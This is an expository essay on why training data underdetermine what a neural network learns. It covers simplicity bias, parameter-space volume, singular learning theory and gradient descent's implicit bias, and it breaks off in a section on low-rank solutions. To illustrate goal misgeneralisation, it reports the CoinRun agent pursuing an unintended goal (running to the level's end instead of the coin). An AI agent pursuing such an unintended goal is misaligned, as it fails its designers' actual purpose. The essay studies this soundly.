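# Which solution deep learning finds among many equally good ones, and whether a capable agent's goals would be simple or random

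## Why training data do not settle what a network learns

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), from image classifiers to chatbots. An engineer picks a flexible mathematical function with thousands, millions or billions of adjustable numbers, collects examples of the wanted behaviour, and has a computer adjust the numbers until the function's outputs match the examples. Usually a great many settings of the numbers match about equally well, and those settings can behave differently on inputs outside the examples. Which setting the procedure reaches, and why, is an old question in machine-learning theory. It also matters for AI safety, because some trained systems are agents, programs that take actions to bring about results, and two agents that behaved the same way in training may have different goals.

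### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a function f(θ, x). The input x is data, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest useful design has one row of hidden units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Once θ is fixed, the network is a function from inputs to outputs, and *solution* refers to that function, regardless of which parameter values produce it.

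Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data, for instance the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent starts from randomly drawn parameters, computes how steeply the loss changes with each of them, and moves them all a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most practical training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or a variant, which computes the slopes on a random batch of examples at each step. A training run depends on a random starting point and a random order of data, and engineers usually control both with a number called the random seed. A *global minimum* is a setting of the parameters that makes the training loss as low as possible. *Generalisation* is good performance on inputs outside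 the training data.

Whether a network has one global minimum or many depends largely on how many parameters it has and how much data it must fit. Suppose the network has D parameters and the training set has N examples, each with q output numbers to get right. A perfect fit means solving qN equations in D unknowns. With fewer unknowns than equations, there is usually no perfect fit, and the parameter setting with the lowest loss is usually unique. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, contrast this with the over-parameterised case, where D exceeds qN. If the network varies smoothly with its parameters, then for almost every training set the zero-loss settings either do not exist or form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. Cooper had already made essentially the same count in *The loss landscape of overparameterized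 neural networks* (2018). A network with a million parameters and 10,000 photographs to sort into ten categories must satisfy 100,000 equations, so its perfect fits, if it has any, form a surface of 900,000 dimensions. Chemnitz and colleagues point out that one then has to ask which global minimum training converges to, as well as whether it converges to one.

### Where the many minima come from

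A loss function can have infinitely many minima that all give the network the same behaviour. Chemnitz and colleagues use a two-parameter example with loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)². One can read this as the loss of a network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂, trained on a single example with input 1 and answer 1. The minima form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, which contains (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). At every point on the curve, the network computes the same function, which returns the input unchanged.

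Larger networks have this redundancy in two standard forms. Swapping two hidden units, with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives short equations for both changes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free scaling factors for a layer of d hidden units. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Rescaling does not work for other activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, though tanh allows sign flips instead. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network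 Parameter Spaces* and also find them in transformers, the design behind current language models. In a transformer, one can reorder whole blocks of the network without changing what it computes.

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies small ReLU networks that learn to copy a target network. If the learner has the same number of hidden units as the target, n, there are n! isolated global minima, which differ only in the order of the hidden units. If the learner has even one more unit, there are infinitely many global minima.

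Multiple minima also arise because different functions can agree on every training example, and this is the source that matters for behaviour. The curves y = x and y = x² both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 2 they give 2 and 4. The two points alone can't determine which curve is right. Zhao and colleagues describe changes to a network's parameters that preserve its outputs on a given batch of data but are not guaranteed to preserve them on any other input.

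Realistic networks seem to have a great deal of freedom in how they fit their training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which image classifiers that generalise well on real labels could also fit labels assigned at random. If a network can fit any labelling, it can fit the correct labels on the training images together with wrong labels on a few thousand other images. The resulting network would make no errors on the training images but would fail badly on new ones. Ordinary training mostly avoids such solutions. The training data cannot explain this, since they are equally compatible with the good solutions and the bad ones.

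Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is central to AI safety, because two networks that perform equally well in training can compute their answers in essentially different ways and behave differently in new situations.

### Whether real systems reach a minimum at all

Small networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), all 50 networks with ten hidden units reached losses below 10⁻¹⁶, which is effectively zero. Small image classifiers routinely label every training picture correctly.

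Large language models can be trained without coming close to a perfect fit. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model with a fully documented training run, which stopped after 400 billion tokens with a training loss of 2.60 and a loss of 2.58 on text outside the training set. Both losses are far from zero, and the loss was still falling. According to the paper's fitted formula, twice as much text would have lowered the held-out loss by about 3 per cent. The model has roughly a billion parameters and 400 billion predictions to get right, so it is not over-parameterised by the count above, and the theorem about a surface of perfect fits does not cover it.

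Some of this gap comes from seeing each text only once. The widely studied Pythia models made a single pass over their data, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). But repetition does not quickly close the gap. Three models in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) went through a small corpus 20 times, and the best training loss was 1.86, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 16 per cent. Developers also have a reason to stop early. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss on held-out text was lowest after 21 passes for the smallest models and 6 for the largest, and further training made the models worse on new text.

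In reinforcement learning (RL) an agent tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The highest obtainable reward is the counterpart of a global minimum, and agents often miss it even in toy worlds. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a grid in which an agent can walk eight steps to a goal or four steps to a pit. When the teacher puts a reward of 5 on the pit, the best plan is still to walk to the goal, which is worth 6.38 after discounting for delay and effort. The agent settles for the pit, worth about 4.0, because it has explored too little. Agents that use neural networks also fall short because they fail to consistently repeat the best behaviour they have found. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the best episodes agents produced during training were two to three times better than the average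 performance of what they learned. Luck may account for part of that gap in games with an element of chance, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The same holds for RL on language models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to its success rate as computing time grew. With their best recipe, the curve levelled off at 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem on every attempt. Other recipes had lower ceilings, and using more precise arithmetic in the last layer was enough to raise the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. These success rates are for held-out problems, so those on the training problems may be higher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) places the plateau well beyond the reach of most training on limited computing budgets.

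So the picture of a surface of perfect solutions fits small classifiers well but large systems only loosely. For language models and RL agents, the relevant solutions are those with *nearly equal* loss or reward. There is decent evidence that such solutions differ. Averaging the predictions of identical models would not change the loss, but in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, averaging the predictions of several separately trained language models gave a lower loss than any single model of that kind reached, even when all of them had read the data in the same order.

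If losses need only be nearly equal, training might select a simpler solution that fits the data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a result from Bayesian statistics showing that, when data are limited, Bayesian inference can favour a simple solution with somewhat higher loss over a complex one with lower loss. They worry that the complex solution may be the one the designer wanted. SGD is not Bayesian inference, as they acknowledge, so how far the result applies to SGD is an open empirical question.

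### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls the outcome of training arbitrary may mean that the same training with a different random seed would have given a different solution, that the data do not determine the outcome, or that the outcome has nothing to do with what the designer wanted. These are quite different claims, but people switch between them.

Even if a million solutions fit the data equally well, training might produce the same one for every random seed because the optimizer or the network's design favours it. The outcome would then not be random, even though the data don't determine it. Seed studies measure how close real networks come to this by repeating one training run many times with different seeds.

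Suppose a clerk mistakenly labels every newsletter in a spam filter's training set as spam. The data then settle how the filter treats newsletters, and with every seed it learns to mark them wrongly as spam. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had this kind of failure in mind in 1960, when he urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", in a passage that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote. Some things that the data leave unsettled, such as the order of the hidden units, vary with every seed but don't matter to designers.

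### What a simple or a random goal would be

A *goal* is an outcome that an agent competently brings about across varied situations. This definition refers only to behaviour, so it leaves open the disputed question of whether the agent also stores the goal as a separate object.

Suppose a dog gets a biscuit whenever it goes to its bed on command, and the bed has always stood in the corner by the radiator. The dog finds its way there from any room and around any furniture, so it has a goal in the behavioural sense. That goal could be to get to the bed or to get to the corner, since the dog would have earned the same biscuits either way. The two goals lead to different places once the owner moves the bed into the hall. If the dog then trots to the empty corner, it is competently pursuing a goal its owner did not intend, rather than being confused or badly trained. The standard example in machine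 learning is the CoinRun agent, which learned a video game with the coin always at the far end of the level and afterwards ran to the end whether or not the coin was there.

Would the goals of a capable trained agent be simple or random? "Random" has at least three meanings here too. On one reading, training amounts to an even draw from all possible goals. Such a draw would almost certainly give something convoluted, because long descriptions vastly outnumber short ones. Of all strings of zeros and ones up to 100 digits long, only about one in a thousand has 90 digits or fewer. (An even draw also needs a list of goals to draw from, and different lists give different odds.)

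A goal can also be random because it depends on accidents during training. Perhaps the dog learned "corner" because of what happened in its first few trials, and a littermate whose first trials went differently learned "bed". Both goals are simple, but which one a dog learns depends on chance. On the last reading of "random", the agent has no consistent goal, only a collection of habits that worked in training and don't lead to any particular outcome elsewhere.

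Of the kinds of random choice, only an even draw over goals conflicts with simplicity, and even then the result depends on whether the draw is over functions or over the network's parameters. An even draw over parameters heavily favours simple functions. For example, if a ReLU hidden unit receives a single positive input, and its weight and constant are drawn at random, each as likely to be negative as positive, then in at least a quarter of the draws both are negative and the unit outputs zero whatever the input. One of the simplest functions therefore takes up at least a quarter of the parameter space. Pakman and colleagues review similar results for whole networks by Pérez and colleagues (2019) and Teney and colleagues (2024), in which randomly drawn parameters gave simple functions far more often than an even draw over functions would. However, that work measured input-output functions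 such as classifiers, and a goal that is short to state in English need not be a simple function for a network to compute.

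## Theory: why simple functions fill more of parameter space

The hidden unit that outputs zero in at least a quarter of random draws is a small example of a general pattern. A network has far more parameter settings than functions, and some functions correspond to vastly more settings than others. Theory explains fairly well which functions those are. It is less settled whether training finds functions in proportion to how many settings produce them.

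### The map from parameters to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the *parameter-function map* as the rule that maps each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Its main example is a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. A function answers yes or no to each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If each of the network's roughly 2,000 parameters is stored in 32 bits, there are about 2^64,000 possible settings, an average of roughly 2^63,900 per function.

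That average does not show how evenly the settings are divided among the functions. The earlier two-parameter network multiplies its input x by two weights in turn. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, two of the nine settings return x, two return −x, and five return zero. The zero function gets five ninths of the settings instead of a third because when one weight is zero, the other can have any value. The volume of a function f, written P(f), is the share of settings that give f when settings are drawn from the distribution that initialises the network.

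### The padding argument

Suppose a computer reads a string of n bits from the left and ignores everything after an instruction to stop. If a program for some function takes up k bits, including the stop instruction, the other n − k bits are free padding. Of the 2^n possible strings, 2^(n−k) begin with this program, so its share is

2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

The length n cancels. A function that fixes 20 bits gets about one string in a million, and one that fixes 30 bits gets about one in a billion. The ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if the strings get longer. Other programs may compute the same function and add to its share, so 2^(−k) is the minimum share.

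In a neural network, units that do nothing can play the role of a stop instruction. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses such units to make the argument exact for networks whose weights each take one of Q values, including zero. Suppose a small "teacher" network with d* hidden units computes a function, and a larger "student" network has d hidden units and the same m inputs. The student computes the same function if d* of its units have the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of its other units are all zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any values. Copying the teacher this way fixes m × d* + d weights, so the function's share of the student's possible weight settings is at least Q^−(m × d* + d).

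A student with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,100 weights. Copying a two-unit teacher fixes 120 of them and leaves 980 free, while copying a four-unit teacher fixes 140. If each weight has 16 possible values, or four bits, the additional 20 weights lower the guaranteed share by a factor of 2⁸⁰. (The true shares may differ by less, since there may be many other ways to compute the more complicated function.)

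In this example, 98 of the 120 fixed weights only keep unused units switched off, a requirement that doesn't appear in the computer-program version. If the student had 10,000 hidden units, matching the same two-unit teacher would fix 10,020 weights. For deeper networks, Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number of parameters that must be fixed to switch off unused units grows more slowly with width if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in many practical designs, because setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off.

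### An upper bound on the share of complex functions

The padding argument guarantees that simple functions fill at least a certain share of parameter space. Some complex functions could also fill a large share, and ruling that out requires an upper bound.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that if a universal computer, which can run any program, is given a random program, the probability of a particular output is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. A neural network of fixed size is a much weaker machine. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) therefore derives a weaker result that applies to any computable rule for turning inputs into outputs.

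Their proof works by constructing a short description for every common output. Given the rule, one can run through all the inputs and list each output with its probability. One then gives the common outputs short code words, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A standard scheme gives an output with probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so an output that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets about 11 bits. Anything common therefore has a short description, and anything without a short description must be rare. For a network, the parameters are the inputs of the rule and the functions are its outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues write the bound as

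P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f.

A short description of an output given the rule implies a short description of the output alone only if the rule itself is simple. Otherwise the output's complexity could come from the rule. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet this condition, because the procedure for reading in the weights and evaluating the network is short, while a typical function of n binary inputs takes 2^n bits to write down. Dingle and colleagues also tried a rule that isn't simple, a 32 × 32 matrix of random numbers. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but these outputs were not especially simple. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that researchers still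 lack a full account of which systems favour simple outputs.

Even where its conditions hold, the bound does not prove that a network has any bias. The 2¹²⁸ functions in the example could all have the same share of parameter space without violating the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence for the bias comes from drawing networks at random.

The bound also allows some simple functions to be rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compare two shapes into which a strand of 15 RNA letters can fold. Both have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as common because the other needs isolated bonds that are hard to form. In an extreme case among networks, a single threshold unit with no hidden layer cannot compute the simple rule "exactly one of the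 two inputs is on" with any weights, so the rule's share of parameter space is zero. Such exceptions have little probability in total. The 2019 paper shows that all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor, which is about one in 500 for Δ = 10. A random draw will therefore usually land near the bound, but a particular simple function may lie far below it.

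Another limit is that nobody can compute K, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Researchers substitute measures based on file compression, which give the digits of π a high complexity even though a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly use a measure that also depends on the order in which a function's inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function.

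K also depends on the choice of programming language. Between two general-purpose languages it can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be larger than the differences that matter. If translation can add up to 50 bits, a function that takes 20 bits in one language may take 70 in another, while a rival that takes 30 bits in the first still takes 30 in the second. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is part of the bias to be explained. In a neural network, the architecture largely plays the role of the language. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ReLU activation was critical to the preference for simple functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preference weakens in networks with tanh activations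 when the initial weights are large. The constants a and b have to be fitted for each map, although *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports that a little sampling is enough.

Each simple function has a larger share of parameter space than each complex one, but a random network may still be complex because there are many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 1,024 times as many 30-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If each 30-bit function has 1/1,024 the share of a 20-bit one, the two groups are equally likely overall. Mingard and colleagues describe this cancellation and find that it holds approximately in a tanh network with small initial weights. If the bias were slightly weaker, with shares falling as 2^(−0.9K), 120-bit functions would together fill about 1,000 times as much parameter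 space as 20-bit functions.

### Adding the training data

Suppose a learner draws parameters at random and keeps only settings that fit the training set S perfectly. Mingard and colleagues use Bayes' rule to give the probability that it ends up with the function f:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the combined share of all functions that fit. Each new example eliminates the functions that get it wrong and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. If a 20-bit function and a 30-bit function with shares of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰ both fit the data, the first stays 1,024 times as likely as the second, however large the training set.

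Now suppose that the 30-bit function is correct and the 20-bit function gives wrong answers on 5 per cent of inputs. The 20-bit function remains more likely until the training data include one of those inputs. The chance that m random examples include none of them is 0.95^m, which is about one half for 14 examples and 0.6 per cent for 100.

One way to implement this learner is *guess-and-check*, which draws random parameters until a network fits all the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that it generalises well if the target function fills a large enough share p of parameter space. Drawing the target would end the search, so the search takes at most about 1/p draws on average. The draws don't depend on the data, so they could be listed in advance. The learner is therefore choosing from about 1/p candidates, however many functions the network could compute.

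A short list is unlikely to contain a bad function that fits the data by luck. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε gets N random examples right with a probability of at most e^(−εN). The chance that any bad candidate on the list does so is at most about e^(−εN)/p. Buzaglo and colleagues also deal with the complication that the length of the list depends on the data. Their result is that the learner's error rate is below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

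N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

where the logarithms are natural. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a target with a share of 2⁻²⁰ needs about 500 examples and one with a share of 2⁻³⁰ needs about 640. The size of the network matters only through p. In the earlier example of a student with 1,100 weights and a two-unit teacher, about 6,900 examples are enough. The standard bound, which counts every setting of the 1,100 weights as a separate candidate, asks for about 61,000.

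Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related theorem that replaces p with P(S), the combined share of all functions that fit. For a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, the theorem gave an upper bound of 13.4 per cent on the expected error, and the measured error was 2.3 per cent. The bound is loose but meaningful, since many older bounds for networks of this kind exceed 100 per cent.

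Guess-and-check is hopelessly impractical for large networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that a random draw would have a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of closely matching the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model. This can be read as a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters. Computers often store a parameter in only 32 bits, so the estimate gives no sign that training found a compact solution. However, the method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true description may be shorter.

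The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. This restriction matters more for goals, because a function can satisfy the guarantee and still behave badly on kinds of input that were absent from training.

### Volume when the weights are continuous

A random draw of real-valued weights will almost never hit a minimum of the loss exactly, so we have to measure the volume of settings that come close. Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* to do this. Let V(c) be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within c of the lowest value. Under fairly general smoothness conditions, V(c) shrinks in proportion to c^λ as c goes to zero, apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Halving c divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller region. A small λ therefore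 corresponds to a short program with a lot of padding.

For the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss of at most c form a disc of radius √c. Its area is πc, so λ = 1. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum like this one, λ is half the number of weights.

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. It is the squared error of the two-weight network from earlier when the input is 1 and the right answer is 0. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss of at most c have an area of

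4√c × [1 + ½ log(1/c)]

Here λ = ½, with an extra logarithmic factor. At c = 0.0001, the area of the cross is about 0.22 and that of the disc is about 0.0003. Making c a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the cross only about sevenfold. The cross shrinks more slowly because, as in the padding argument, setting one weight to zero leaves the other free to take any value.

The learning coefficient also determines how Bayesian inference trades simplicity against accuracy. Take a region of parameter space around a solution with average loss L per example, and let n be the number of examples. The region's weight in the Bayesian calculation is the integral of e^(−n × loss) over the region, counted under the initial distribution. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute little, so the integral is roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), or e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative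 logarithm of this is the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive from this formula the trade-off mentioned earlier between a simple solution and a more accurate one. The region with the lower free energy is more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable, though this can require a very large n.

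Suppose the simple solution has λ = 10, the complex one has λ = 20, and there are a million examples. The simple solution then has a free energy advantage of 10 × ln(10⁶) ≈ 138, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per example, so it is favored unless its loss per example is worse by more than that. If the losses are equal, the odds are 10⁶⁰ to one in its favor, but if its loss is worse by 2 × 10⁻⁴, they are about 10²⁷ to one against it. With a larger gap of 0.001 per example, the simple solution is favored only until there are about 117,000 examples.

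These odds leave out constant factors in the volumes. At this sample size, a millionfold difference in volume between two regions with the same λ changes the odds as much as a difference of 1 in λ. The formula also describes the neighbourhood of a minimum, whereas large language models usually stop training at a loss well above a minimum. Partly for this reason, Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume around a trained network instead of only the exponent.

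### Whether training samples in proportion to volume

All these results concern a learner that picks low-loss regions of parameter space in proportion to their volume. Gradient descent isn't designed to do this, since it starts at one point and moves downhill. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore need an assumption, which they call informal, that "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly".

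They also report some evidence against it. After training, their networks' weights had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed for random draws. With the smaller variance in their formula, the error bound rose above 50 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. They suggest that SGD may be biased towards better solutions than its starting distribution and the parameter-function map alone would predict. An experiment in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used guess-and-check instead of SGD to draw networks, because SGD might favour particular parts of the solution set.

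Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the exact Bayesian distribution. SGD with suitable added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD's end points also don't follow the Bayesian distribution within a single valley of the loss. They defend the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of its basin, which is the set of all parameter settings from which training flows into that region.

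The weaker claim is much easier to believe. If the starting point were the only source of randomness, it would be true by construction, because the chance of reaching a valley would equal the chance of starting somewhere that drains into it. But the padding argument and the learning coefficient measure the size of the valley floor, and a valley with a wide floor could still have a small catchment. Getting from the weaker claim to a preference for simple functions therefore also requires that valleys with wide floors tend to have large catchments.

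Some experimental evidence supports applying the Bayesian picture to SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorised solution with a higher one. Bayesian inference predicts the same order as n grows. However, this evidence comes from one toy task, and training steps are not the same as additional examples.

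*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that volume alone gives worse results than gradient descent in at least one setting. The setting is matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is essentially a product of weight matrices. Guess-and-check generalises worse there as the matrices get wider, eventually falling behind gradient descent, but it improves as the number of layers grows. The result for width is not surprising, because every extra unit has to be silenced. In the two-layer example, each one needs its own zero, so the guaranteed share of a two-unit teacher's function falls steadily as the student gets wider.

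The optimizer can also reduce the advantage that simple functions have in parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular variant of SGD, do this by moving somewhat more evenly through the space of functions.

Pakman and colleagues object to explaining good generalisation by the volume of parameter space that solutions fill. Whether a function generalises well depends on the test inputs, so the claim that solutions that generalise well fill more space also depends on those inputs, not just on the network and its training set. They consider simplicity bias more basic because it is a well-defined property of the network and its initial distribution. In their experiments comparing SGD directly with random sampling, SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

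This reformulation seems right to me in substance, but it splits the explanation into two claims: that simple functions fill more of parameter space, and that the functions people want networks to learn are simple.

The second claim is about the world, so no theorem about networks can establish it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a preference for simple functions helps when the data have a simple structure and probably hurts when they are closer to random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects to using the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, because the simplicity of the world was supposed to explain that success.

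Even in a simple world, the simplest function that fits the training data may be the wrong one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* cites shortcut learning as a known case where the preference for simple functions does harm. In shortcut learning, the network relies on an easy cue, such as the grass behind every cow in its training pictures.

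## Theory: how the optimizer chooses among solutions with equal loss

Volume matters only if training samples solutions roughly in proportion to it. Gradient descent follows one path through parameter space, and in simple models mathematicians can work out exactly where that path ends.

### One equation with two unknowns

Take a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on a single example with input (1, 2) and answer 5. A perfect fit requires

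w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The solutions form a line that contains (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). These three solutions are different functions, because they return 5, 1 and 0 on the new input (1, 0).

The loss is half the squared error, r²/2, where r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5. Its slope is r for the first weight and 2r for the second, so every step of gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first. From (0, 0), the weights travel through points of the form (t, 2t) and reach the line r = 0 at (1, 2). From (3, 0), they travel through (3 + t, 2t) and reach it at (3.4, 0.8).

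Each run ends at the solution closest to its starting point. For a start at the origin, that is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same holds for any number of weights. Training moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, so the part of the starting weights outside those directions doesn't change. After the run from (3, 0), the model returns 3.4 on the new input, but it already returned 3 before training.

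If we instead write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, the model can still fit the example, but the weights move differently. With very small steps, w₁ changes at the rate −4r × w₁ and w₂ at the rate −8r × w₂. Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, and w₂'s percentage growth rate is twice that of w₁. By the time w₁ has grown tenfold, w₂ has grown a hundredfold. If both weights start at 0.01, training ends at about (0.16, 2.42). If both start at 0.0001, it ends at about (0.016, 2.49). As the starting value shrinks towards zero, the end point approaches (0, 2.5), a *sparse* solution that ignores the first input.

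In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solve a version of this model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, u² − v². If u and v both start at α, the model initially returns zero for every input, whatever α is, but α still determines which solution training reaches. For the equation above, their formula gives (1.00, 2.00) for α = 10, (0.92, 2.04) for α = 1 and (0.16, 2.42) for α = 0.1. Large starting values lead to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and tiny ones to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse.

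So the initial weights and the parametrisation both affect which solution training finds, even when two models can represent the same functions and start out computing the same one. This can determine whether a model generalises. Woodworth and colleagues show that when the right answer depends on only a few of d inputs, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of d if the initial weights are tiny, but in proportion to d if they are large. However, the weights may have to start exponentially small to reach the sparse solution, so practical training may find a solution between these two extremes.

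Their experiments show a similar transition in ReLU networks. When the initial weights are large, a network hardly changes its internal features during training and mostly reweights the ones it began with. Researchers call this the *lazy* or *kernel* regime. When the initial weights are small, the network builds new features, which is called the *rich* regime.

### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train with a loss that never quite reaches zero. For a correctly classified example, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m measures how firmly the model gives the right answer. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles m and leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. If a straight boundary separates the two classes, gradient descent can lower the loss forever by making the weights larger. The direction of the weights determines the answers, and infinitely many directions classify every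 training example correctly.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the *maximum margin*, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose one example lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 2. When the weights have norm 10, their losses are about e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the nearer example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient (for inputs of similar size). The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the nearest examples, and following it moves the boundary away from them.

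Unlike in the two-weight equation, the effect of the starting point fades here, because the weights grow without limit and their initial values become negligible. But the weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t, while the distance from that direction is of order 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only roughly halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence explains why classifiers often keep improving on new data long after they label every training example correctly.

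*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats maximum margin as the classification counterpart of minimum norm in regression, and describes each as selecting one of infinitely many predictors that fit the data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links margin to generalisation through standard theorems, which guarantee a low error rate for linear classifiers with a large margin.

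The result also extends beyond linear models. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li (2020) with an analogous theorem for homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Lyu and Li also found that margins in small image classifiers kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. However, the theory describes the very late stages of training, and a language model that stops at a loss of 2.6 is far from reaching them.

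### Low rank, and when random fitting fails

Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its top row and 2 in the lower left corner. Any number could go in the last cell, but if the second row is a multiple of the first, the number must be 4. The table then has *rank* one. Rank is the number of independent row patterns needed to build a table. Filling in missing cells is called matrix completion, and low rank in this problem is analogous to sparsity in a list of weights.

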